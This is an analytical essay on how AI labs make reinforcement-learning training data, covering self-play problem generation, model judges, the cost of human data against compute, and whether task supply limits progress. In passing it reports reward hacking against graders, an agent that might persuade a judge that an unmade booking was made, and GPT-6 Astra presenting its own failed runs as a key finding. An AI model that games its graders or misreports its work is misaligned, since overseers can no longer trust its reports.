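In self-play, the same model writes the problems and solves them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) does this with short Python programs. Suppose the model writes a program that returns the number of days in a month, and chooses February 2024 as the input. Python runs the program and returns 29. This yields three kinds of problem:

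- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction.** Given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Before a problem enters the training set, software checks that the program runs, is safe and gives the same result every time, so the answer is correct by construction. The trained model did better on average at coding and maths than comparable models whose RL used tens of thousands of problems selected by people. It was still pretrained on human text and relied on a programming language that people designed.

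The model also needs a reason to write problems of the right difficulty. If a share $\bar{p}$ of the attempts at a problem succeed, a simple reward for writing it is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{p} = 0 \\ 1 - \bar{p} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A problem earns no reward if the model always solves it or never solves it. The highest reward goes to problems that the model can only just solve. But a problem can be difficult without being useful. For example, a program that multiplies long numbers is hard to follow by hand, but practising this may teach the model little about programming.

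When no interpreter can supply the answer, some methods treat the model's most common answer as correct. Li and colleagues caution that such labels can become less accurate as the problems get harder. If a model answers a yes-or-no question nine times, with a 70% chance of being right each time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If that chance falls to 40% on a harder question, the majority is right only 27% of the time. Training would then mostly reinforce wrong answers on the problems from which the model has most to learn.

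### Models as judges

A model can replace the human rater on tasks without a single right answer. Model judges often agree fairly well with people, as they did in Mercor's APEX evaluation. But agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence that a judge will stay accurate in training, because the model it grades keeps adjusting its answers to score well. If most of the judge's errors favour longer answers, the answers will get longer, and the judge will be wrong more often than it was in the evaluation. Li and colleagues also report that superficial cues can sway model judges.

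GLM-5's developers combine three kinds of grader because each has a different weakness. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. A reward model, which scores each answer, is efficient and consistent but easier to exploit. A language model used as a grader is harder to exploit, but its scores vary more.

They also found that training only on model-written answers makes a model's style verbose and formulaic. A judge that scores this style highly won't correct it, so they added answers by expert human writers as examples of better prose.

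Kimi K2 judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs, using general rubrics, others that guard against reward hacking, and some that human annotators wrote for particular situations. To keep the judge from drifting, Moonshot continually retrains it on problems whose answers software can check. Moonshot hopes that a model that gets better at judging maths also gets better at judging essays. This seems plausible for factual errors and faulty arguments, but less so for humour or tact.

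Models can write the rubrics too. *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents entirely on synthetic tasks with model-made rubrics. Its largest model, with 35 billion parameters, came close to closed-source agents or beat them across eight benchmarks. These tasks involve finding facts, writing reports and citing sources, so a grader can check the work against documents, but no document the model can look up records a client's tolerance for legal risk.

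Pandya and colleagues make the judge more reliable by narrowing its task. The judge gets only the agent's answer, or a list of changes in the database, together with the correct result, and decides whether they match. An answer of $288 counts as correct if the database has $287.62. The judge doesn't see the rollout or the agent's account of what it did, so an agent can't persuade it that a room was booked when the database has no booking. The method works only when success leaves such a record. When the researchers later used RL, they added a second judge that scores individual steps, and training with the combined reward raised the model's score on held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%.

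### Automation at the data vendors

Vendors use models heavily themselves, from interviewing applicants to grading. Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor spends three times as much on models as on its employees' salaries, and that this spending pays for itself by making the staff better at their jobs. He gave no breakdown, so it isn't clear how much of the spending replaces people and how much goes on testing tasks, which Mercor would have to do regardless of how many people it employed.

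In the first half of 2026, Mercor paid its expert contractors about $410 million and had about $205 million left. If it had spent all of the remainder on salaries and running models, with three times as much going to models as to salaries, the models would have cost about $154 million. So unless Mercor was losing a lot of money, it still spent more than two and a half times as much on contractors as on models.

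Foody argues that demand for experts will grow as models improve, because no model comes with knowledge of how a particular company does its work. He has an obvious interest in this being true, but a company's unwritten habits are missing from GitHub and the web. AI developers can hire experts to describe those habits. DeepSeek's arrangement with its partners is cheaper, because people who use a model at work demonstrate how they do things and correct its mistakes without anyone paying them to produce training data.

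## What laboratories spend on human data and on compute

The price of one trace or one task doesn't show how much of a lab's budget goes to people. Researchers' estimates of the total cost of human data range from about a twentieth of the cost of computing to thousands of times that cost, mostly because they count different things.

### Vendors' revenue and final training runs

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, estimates that the major data-labelling companies' combined revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the total reported cost of the computing used to train leading models released that year. The companies include Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and the models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B, Grok 2, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.

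Revenue is a sensible starting point because customers actually paid it, but Zhu and Kang's two totals cover different amounts of work. A lab that buys preference judgements in 2024 may use them in that year's model, in the next one and in several experiments that it never releases. Zhu and Kang include the whole purchase in the human data total, but they include only the final run of each released model in the compute total. This leaves out the earlier research, where most trial runs and failures happen.

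The two totals also cover different buyers. The computing total excludes Google, so anything Google paid these vendors raises only the human total. However, the human total is based on vendors' revenue, so it leaves out spending on the labs' own data teams. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house.

Zhu and Kang also report that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew only 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't be the growth of the whole market, because Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and Mercor, which they say drove most of the increase, was still tiny. It looks like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which a very small company can count as much as a very large one. Zhu and Kang don't expect such growth to continue.

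### MiniMax-M1 and SkyRL-SQL

Zhu and Kang support the market total with two models whose developers published computing costs and training set sizes. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, cost about $500,000 in computing and used around 140,000 examples for RL. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions in everyday language into database queries, cost $360 to train on 600 examples. At the same assumed price, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the training.

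If each example is used in one run, the ratio is simply

$$\frac{\text{price of an example}}{\text{computing per example}}.$$

MiniMax spent $3.57 on computing per example, and the SkyRL-SQL developers spent $0.60. Zhu and Kang say their conclusion that human data costs more than computing would hold even if their figure of $100 per example were ten times too high. At $10 per example, human data would still cost about 3 times as much as computing for MiniMax and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

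However, both data costs are estimates rather than records of what anyone paid. MiniMax doesn't disclose its spending on data, and Zhu and Kang say their $14 million applies if people, rather than another model, labelled the examples. Some maths problems cost almost nothing, whereas vendors usually charge well over $100 for an expert-built agent task, so a single price for all 140,000 examples is a guess that could be too high or too low.

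The two cases also involve very little computing per example. If a frontier lab buys a task for $1,000 and spends Mechanize's figure of $2,400 on training with it, the ratio of data spending to compute spending is 0.42. If the lab uses the task in only one run, at $480, the ratio rises to 2.1, even though the lab has bought the same human work.

### Counting all the research

Labs use far more computing for research than their final training runs require. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) computing in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on serving its models. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. It also depends on how Epoch interpreted a research computing cost of $1 billion a year, "amortized over multiple years". Epoch took this to mean two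 years, and therefore $2 billion of actual spending.

GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive final run in that budget. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values near the middle of those ranges (70,000 chips for 128 days at $2 per chip-hour), the run would cost about $430 million, or 9% of R&D compute spending. Even the highest value for all three gives just under $1.2 billion, or 24%.

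GPT-4o was much cheaper to train. Epoch estimates that its training took between $10^{25}$ and $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If each chip sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the run cost between $14 million and $70 million.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in 2025, so a count of models released in 2024 omits it. If the vendors' total revenue was $1.5 billion, a ratio of 3.1 implies that the final runs cost about $480 million, and adding GPT-4.5 would lower the ratio to 1.6.

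Human data may cost less than computing if we count all R&D computing instead of only final training runs. If human data costs 3.1 times as much as final runs, it costs more than all R&D computing only when final runs make up more than 32% of R&D computing spending. If final runs make up 10%, which is plausible for OpenAI in 2024, and the other developers were similar, human data costs only 0.31 times as much as R&D computing. As a check, Scale AI's revenue that year from all its customers was about 17% of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing.

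In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, which was projected at about $19 billion for 2026, roughly twice the 2025 figure. They conclude that compute spending will "still dwarf" spending on environments, even after allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

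Anthropic had discussed spending the $1 billion but had not necessarily spent it. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts of six or seven figures a quarter. At $1 million a quarter, a lab would need 250 such contracts to spend $1 billion in a year, though some contracts are larger and some of the money would go to in-house teams. Besides environments, labs also buy human data such as traces, rubrics and ratings. Even if all human data together cost three times as much as the environments, the total would be less than a sixth of OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing.

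### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

A lab's own accounts should be better evidence than outside estimates. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, dates from 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes gives no figure for human data, and the compute expense isn't split between training and serving customers.

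The reported totals still limit what human data could have cost. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, gives an operating loss of about $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.163 billion for the first half of 2025. Operating expenses were therefore about $3.26 billion, of which roughly $930 million went to everything except compute and infrastructure. That included salaries, sales and offices as well as experts. Even if Anthropic had spent all of it on human data, it would have spent only 0.4 times as much on human data as on compute.

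The same calculation is less useful for the first half of 2026, because other operating expenses had grown to about $8 billion, or 0.9 times compute spending, and a company with $16 billion of half-yearly revenue has many expenses besides human data. Both limits assume that Anthropic doesn't book its payments to data vendors under compute and infrastructure.

We can also compare the $1 billion for environments with Anthropic's compute spending instead of OpenAI's. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which brings the total for the first nine months to almost $19 billion. Much of this went on serving customers. If serving took 30% of revenue, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's margin, about $9 billion was left for research and training. The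 $1 billion for environments is 11% of that, and the share would be lower over a full twelve months.

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* cites Financial Times figures taken from audited accounts. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on R&D and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. The reported R&D figure combines computing with staff and other research costs, and does not list data separately. The projection for 2026 is the same amount but covers computing alone. If R&D computing cost about $9.5 billion in 2025, as Barber and Denain's figures imply, a similar amount was left for everything else in R&D. Because that remainder also had to cover researchers' pay, human data would almost certainly have cost less than computing.

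OpenAI has since raised its planned spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company expected to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. Mercor's gross revenue from all customers, at its October 2026 rate of $3 billion a year, is about 9% of the 2026 figure.

These figures are also evidence against Zhu and Kang's expectation that computing costs would grow more slowly in the coming years. In You's analysis, spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, from $433 million in 2023, and threefold a year at OpenAI. Mercor has grown faster, but it started from almost nothing and is only one vendor.

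### Pricing the labour behind pretraining text

The largest ratios come from estimating what it would have cost to pay people to write the text that developers collect for pretraining. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated each dataset's replacement cost, the price of producing an equally large body of coherent text from scratch.

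They deliberately chose low numbers. Their imaginary writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A thousand words therefore cost

$$\frac{1{,}000}{30 \times 60} \times \$3.85 \approx \$2.14.$$

At that rate, a novel would cost $150 and the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560. The publisher invested $32 million in the fifteenth edition, not counting printing. Kandpal and Raffel note that their own paper would have taken about two hours to write at this speed but took considerably longer.

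Several recent datasets are still estimated to cost more than $10 billion. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and people had written all the text, the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra would cost $16 billion. Kandpal and Raffel summarize the datasets as costing 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, but their results include a ratio of 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. The ratio for GPT-4 is 300. Their training costs cover hardware, energy and, for some models, research staff salaries.

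Almost nobody has paid this money. Publishers such as Reuters and Wiley, and platforms such as Reddit, have sold licences to AI developers, but most people who wrote web text have received nothing. The paper argues that developers owe them something. Its estimate supports that argument by showing how much work the developers got for free, but it isn't evidence of what any lab budgets for data.

Labs would not necessarily spend these sums if they had to pay. Of ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined, eight would owe more than 10% of a year's revenue for one dataset, and three would owe more than a full year's revenue. Developers facing such a bill would train on less text, repeat it more often or have models write more of it. Kandpal and Raffel propose studying how to divide a fixed budget between data and training, much as researchers already work out the best model size for a fixed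 amount of computing.

They also consider the objection that a programmer who learns from a blog post doesn't owe its author a share of her next pay rise. When they wrote, courts were still hearing cases on whether that reasoning extends to a company that copies trillions of words, which is a dispute about both law and fairness. Compulsory payment might also mean that only the richest companies could afford to train large models.

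### The estimates side by side

Each ratio in the table is the cost of human data divided by the cost of compute. A ratio above 1 means human data costs more.

| Comparison | Counted as human data | Counted as computing | Year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, whole market | Revenue of data-labelling vendors | Final runs of leading released models | 2024 | 3.1 |
| Zhu and Kang, MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 examples at an assumed $100 | Training run, $500,000 | 2025 | 28 |
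| Zhu and Kang, SkyRL-SQL | 600 examples at an assumed $100 | Training run, $360 | 2025 | 167 |
| Scale AI and OpenAI | Scale AI's revenue from all customers, $870 million | OpenAI's R&D computing, $5 billion | 2024 | 0.17 |
| Barber and Denain | $1 billion that Anthropic discussed for environments | OpenAI's projected R&D computing, $19 billion | 2025–26 | 0.05 |
| Anthropic's accounts | All operating expenses except compute, $0.93 billion | Compute and infrastructure, including serving, $2.33 billion | First half of 2025 | at most 0.4 |
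| Kandpal and Raffel | Unpaid labour behind pretraining text, at $3.85 an hour | Hardware, energy and some salaries for one model | 2016–2024 | 10 to 6,000 |

Most of these numbers can be true together. A developer who already has a base model and a recipe, and trains the model once on new expert examples, may well pay more for the examples than for the run. SkyRL-SQL is an extreme case. A frontier lab also pays for pretraining, thousands of experiments and failed runs, none of which needs a new batch of expert work each time. The evidence favours Barber and Denain when the lab's whole research budget is counted.

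Zhu and Kang say they mean marginal costs, the extra spending on the final run. But their data total includes everything the vendors sold that year, so it isn't marginal in the same sense. A consistent comparison would be between the cost of one model's final run and the cost of the human data bought for that model, but no frontier lab has published what it spent on human data for a single model.

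### Expensive per trace, small in total

Human data can cost a lot per unit and still take up a small share of a lab's budget. An accepted trace of a 40-hour task costs $16,800, which is 2,240 times the $7.50 cost of a rollout at Mechanize's price. But a lab that bought 10,000 such traces would pay $168 million, about 0.5% of what OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026.

To spend the full $32 billion on traces, OpenAI would have to buy 1.9 million of them. Producing them would take about 142 million expert hours, including time spent on rejected attempts. Mercor's whole network worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace it would need about 14 years to fill the order.

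Labs spend little on traces in total partly because each one is expensive. They use experts where nothing cheaper will do and look for substitutes everywhere else. If the price fell, they could buy so many more traces that their total spending on them rose. We therefore can't infer from the share of the budget whether traces are cheap, or how much a lab would lose without them. Barber and Denain expect computing to remain by far the larger expense, but they still describe making tasks and environments as a key bottleneck.

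## What the balance implies for capability gains

Labs can buy chips more easily than good tasks, so the supply of tasks should affect which skills models learn and how soon. Researchers disagree about how strong that effect is and how long it will last now that models can build some tasks themselves.

### Faster progress where checking is cheap

Leandro von Werra, of the AI company Hugging Face, argues in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* that how well models perform a skill depends on how much good data exists for it. Early language models could write recipes and advertisements, which are common on the web, but they couldn't program or do much mathematics. They learned to program once developers made better use of GitHub and similar sites, where von Werra counts 28 million public repositories and 500 million merged pull requests a year. For mathematics, developers searched the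 web for university exercises and had models write more material. Alibaba's Qwen team gathered up to a trillion tokens this way.

Science has been harder, because a published paper leaves out the failed experiments and most of the discussion about what the measurements mean. A model can't simply write the missing records, because checking them would often require an experiment. Von Werra expects science to lag until researchers record how they work or build good simulations.

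Recent results fit this account. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems with checkable answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model did much worse at ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

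The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

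A lack of data may not fully explain these weaknesses. The web contains an enormous number of finished graphics, though von Werra could reply that it rarely contains the rejected drafts and the reasons for rejecting them. Greenblatt instead emphasises how easily work can be checked. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he describes models doing work that would take a person months, on software projects with clear goals and easy-to-run tests. As of March 2026, he put the models' 50% time horizon on such projects at between a month and several years, provided the work needed few new ideas. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected a factor of four. The horizon on these projects is far shorter at 90% reliability.

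Greenblatt argues that when work is easy to check, a lab can use the checks to train the model with RL, and the finished model can also write its own tests and fix its mistakes as it works. Suppose a project has 50 stages and the model has a 20% chance of making a serious mistake in each. Without checks, it completes the project about once in 70,000 attempts. If tests catch 95% of the mistakes and the model repairs all of those, the chance of an undetected mistake falls to 1% per stage, and the model completes the project about 60% of the time.

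Greenblatt thinks a model's performance depends more on its ability to check its own work in deployment than on the lab's ability to check that work in training. Designers can write rubrics for training tasks, but customers' requests come without rubrics, so the model has to judge its own drafts. If he is right, paying designers for more training data would close only part of the gap.

Models are also improving at work that is hard to check, though from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index tests them on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that task. Ethan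 Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe than before because they are no longer simple errors and invented facts.

### How long a lead lasts

Von Werra also argues that no lab with a public API can stay ahead for long, because competitors can train on its model's outputs. A lab might pay experts to teach its model a skill, and rivals could then copy much of the result for the price of some queries.

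Scores published by Epoch AI allow a rough check. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about a month after an American model had passed its score. By the same measure, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind in November 2025, and its successor Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind in July 2026. Rivals catch up within months, but the gap has not closed as von Werra predicted. It is unclear from the scores how much of the catching up came from distillation, since Chinese developers also run large-scale RL.

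A lead of four to seven months gives a lab little time to earn back what it spent on exclusive expert data. It can protect the investment by keeping its best model in-house, where outsiders can't query it. Von Werra says labs already train large models they never release, and use them to write training data for smaller ones.

### Whether human-made tasks set the pace

The people Barber and Denain interviewed called good tasks a bottleneck. Some observers infer that if labs have been training on flawed environments, their models should improve sharply once the environments get better.

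Greenblatt argued against that forecast in September 2025. He wrote that labs had been improving their environments all along, and that those improvements had already helped produce the steady trend in capabilities. The trend consists of such advances, and progress would slow without them, although people inside a lab tend to think each one is big enough to break the trend. Moving staff to environments also takes them away from other work that was probably almost as useful. Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in 20 years that had broken the trend, deep learning at scale and the scaling up of pretraining.

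One test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI, combines at least four benchmark scores per model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. The highest score rose from 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year. The table extends that trend past the date of Greenblatt's essay.

| Date | Record holder | Score if the trend continued | Actual score |
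|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 160.5 | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.4 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 168.6 | 174 |

Greenblatt's expectation held almost exactly until June. Labs spent heavily on environments during those months, and the index rose no faster than before. Fable 5.2 then scored about five points above the trend line, equal to more than four months of progress at the old rate. The 90% confidence range for a leading model's score typically extends about three points either way, so measurement error alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also find the score above trend in *The Epoch Brief*, but call it "just one data point".

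Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but by the time Fable 5.2 appeared, several models had done better than he expected and he had predicted that it would be faster. His reasons included a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining, and better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work on a large project. He didn't cite a breakthrough in environments, so an above-trend score in November doesn't clearly support the forecast he had disputed.

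The ECI can't isolate the effect of environments because it measures the combined result of many changes. A new model may have better tasks, more pretraining, a better algorithm and longer reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score sped up by 90% around April 2024, roughly when labs were developing reasoning models and putting more effort into RL. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so part of that gain comes from using more computing per question. To measure the effect of environments, a lab would have to train the same base model twice with equal computing, once on old environments and once on new ones, and publish both results.

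A steady trend is also compatible with a shortage of tasks. If each further 14 points takes ten times as many sound tasks, a lab that expands its supply tenfold every year will gain 14 points a year, even though it would progress faster with more tasks and slower with fewer. Greenblatt's argument is a good reason not to expect a sudden leap from better environments, but it doesn't imply that labs could stop improving them.

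### What more computing for RL buys

Ord's estimate that a lab needs 10,000 times as much RL computing to match a hundredfold increase in the computing a model uses to answer comes from curves that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. On the AIME maths exam, 100 times as much RL computing raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much computing spent on answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. In both cases, each tenfold increase in computing added a roughly constant number of percentage points, but the gain from RL was only half as large. In a later chart that combines o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL computing.

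Ord argues that this was still a bargain because RL started out so small. If RL uses $r$ times as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}.$$

| RL compute before the increase | RL compute after the increase | Total training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 10% of pretraining | 1.09 |
| 10% of pretraining | Equal to pretraining | 1.8 |
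| Equal to pretraining | 10 times pretraining | 5.5 |
| 10 times pretraining | 100 times pretraining | 9.2 |

Each row gives about the same improvement, which Ord equates to letting the model write three times as many tokens, but the compute required rises from 9% more in the first row to more than nine times as much in the last. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He calculates that, starting from xAI's Grok 4, this would need five new data centres for every GPU in the company's existing one, and five years of the world's electricity. In November 2025 he expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL scaling while it still required relatively little compute, and then very little further gain.

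Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion about timing earlier in 2025. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, which almost certainly refers to RL compute. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, even a thousandfold gap between RL and the largest training runs would close in a year. RL could then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, so the next tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of four.

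Developers had disclosed little about how much room RL still had to grow. Epoch estimated that R1's RL used about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining, although the GPU-hours DeepSeek later published imply a smaller share. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute for RL, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Those two models had already learned from other models' reasoning traces, so their figures are weak evidence of how much RL a lab needs when it has no stronger model to copy.

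The forecast of rapid growth came true at xAI within months. When the company launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much computing as pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point by November. None of the three has published the figures that would show when they reached it.

The ECI has not shown the slowdown that might have followed. The record stayed on its trend line until June 2026 and then rose above it. This is partly consistent with Ord's view, because he expected another jump or two, and because labs that find RL expensive can put more computing into pretraining, as Greenblatt thinks they did in 2026. But Ord also expected most further gains from RL to require much longer reasoning, and on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, a newer model scored higher in less time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at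 roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are simulated times, not token counts, so faster processing may explain part of the difference.

The curves also describe particular models trained on particular tasks. They show how much a lab gains by running the same recipe for longer, but a better recipe can start from a higher point or improve faster. Epoch made a similar argument in reply to Ord, saying that RL had become more efficient since o1 and o3. Better tasks are one way to improve the recipe, and they matter more once a lab can no longer multiply its RL compute every few months.

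Larger runs also need more tasks. If a lab uses ten times as much computing on the same tasks, its model will soon pass most of them and have little left to learn from them. Epoch warned in 2025 that labs might struggle to find or write enough diverse problems, and that nobody knew how well reasoning training would carry over to fields with less definite answers.

Even if RL speeds up progress only temporarily, models would keep the gains. The time horizons METR measures doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, compared with about every seven months before. Two years at the faster rate would make horizons roughly ten times as long as two years at the slower rate would, and progress would continue from that higher level even if it then returned to the old rate.

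### One profession at a time

Labs pay lawyers to teach models law and bankers to teach them finance. In *Thoughts on AI Progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) sees this as evidence that models learn poorly. If AI were close to learning on the job as people do, he argues, labs would have no reason to build special environments for Excel or web browsing, because the model could pick up those skills at work. If models do need this preparation, he concludes, human-level AI isn't imminent. He makes a similar argument about robots. A person can learn to operate a robot by remote control with very little practice, so he thinks the hardware is already good enough for useful work, but robots still need a model that learns as readily as a person does.

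In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared two hypothetical students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career. He thinks today's models resemble the first student because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

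Patel's dilemma leaves out an economic reason to train models in advance. A company has to train each of its 1,000 new employees, but a lab can train a model once and run a million copies. Even if a model could learn Excel on the job in a week, teaching it beforehand would save customers a great deal of time. So the market for expert tasks doesn't prove that models can't learn on the job, although their weak results on Epoch's design task, after many examples, suggest that they are still bad at it.

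Barnett and colleagues accept that current RL produces brittle skills, and attribute this to the small number of training environments. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a separate model for each language task. GPT-3 learned from such varied text that it could attempt a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Barnett and colleagues expect RL to make the same transition when labs train on thousands of varied environments. They point out that people would have needed tens of thousands of years to write GPT-3's training text, while R1's maths problems represent only a few years of human work. On this view, nobody has yet tried RL at the scale where broad skill should appear. But they doubt that copying existing software would by itself teach models to manage people or plan in areas other than software.

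In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, go further. They argue that high-quality human data is running out as a source of progress and that agents should learn mainly from their own long-running experience, with rewards based on outcomes in the world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. Their example of what experience can add is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with around 100,000 formal proofs from people and generated 100 million more. But a computer can check each formal proof immediately, while a health assistant may wait months to learn whether its advice worked, and other causes will also have affected the result.

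The evidence on how far RL transfers is mixed. RL on tasks DeepSeek invented, such as travel planning, improved V3.2 on separate tests of tool use, while RL on code and search alone didn't. This supports the idea that variety in training tasks matters. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, also looks like broad skill, although OpenAI doesn't say how much the model practiced on similar games.

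Epoch AI checked four measures for faster progress after reasoning models arrived and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused RL on such a restricted setup. A broad improvement in ability should have raised that score faster too. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

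Greenblatt's experience of automating research supports this. He finds that models have poor taste, meaning that they are bad at making sensible choices when the answer isn't obvious. In his view, taste improves through pretraining or through RL in the relevant field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. He thinks pretraining progresses two or three times more slowly than AI overall. This would explain why a model can rebuild a large program and still misread its own failed experiment.

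Labs might be able to affect much of the economy without broad generalisation, by training models for one occupation after another. Suppose a lab bought 5,000 tasks at $2,000 each for each of 1,000 occupations. The five million tasks would cost $10 billion, and training on them at $2,400 per task would cost another $12 billion. The $22 billion total is less than the $32 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on training in 2026. Experts' time would be a greater constraint than money. At ten hours per task, the work would take 50 million hours, or five years at the pace of Mercor's whole network in the second quarter of 2026.

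Even 5,000 tasks might not be enough. Training on Mercor's 1,928 expert tasks raised one model's success rate on similar work from 16% to 27%, which is far from competence. Many occupations also involve physical work or dealing with people. All occupations change, so the lab would have to keep buying tasks. If training in one occupation helped with the next, each new one would need fewer tasks and the whole effort would take less than five years. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the disputed question of how well training generalises.

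### Models that build their own training environments

DeepSeek already trains V4.1-Flash to build tasks, and a model that learns from better tasks may then build better ones. In 2025, Greenblatt thought this loop could in principle accelerate progress. He expected the effect to be gradual, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone, with no obvious threshold in between.

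Whether the loop speeds up depends on two numbers. Let $n$ be how many times more sound tasks the lab needs for the next gain of the same size, and let $m$ be how many times faster the improved model lets the lab produce them. If tasks are the only limit, and one gain took $T$ months, the next takes

$$T \times \frac{n}{m}.$$

If one gain took six months and the next requires ten times as many tasks, the next will take 20 months with a model that triples the rate of task production, or three months with a model that multiplies it by 20. Progress can therefore slow down even if the loop works, in the sense that every model builds tasks faster than the last.

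Human checking limits $m$. If an expert task takes ten hours and two of those hours go to checks only a person can do, automating the rest makes production at most five times faster. Greenblatt is unsure whether building environments is the kind of easily checked work that models now excel at. People can't quickly tell whether an environment is sound, and researchers don't know how much harm a moderate share of flawed ones does. The human share is likely to stay larger in fields such as law, where no test suite can check the work.

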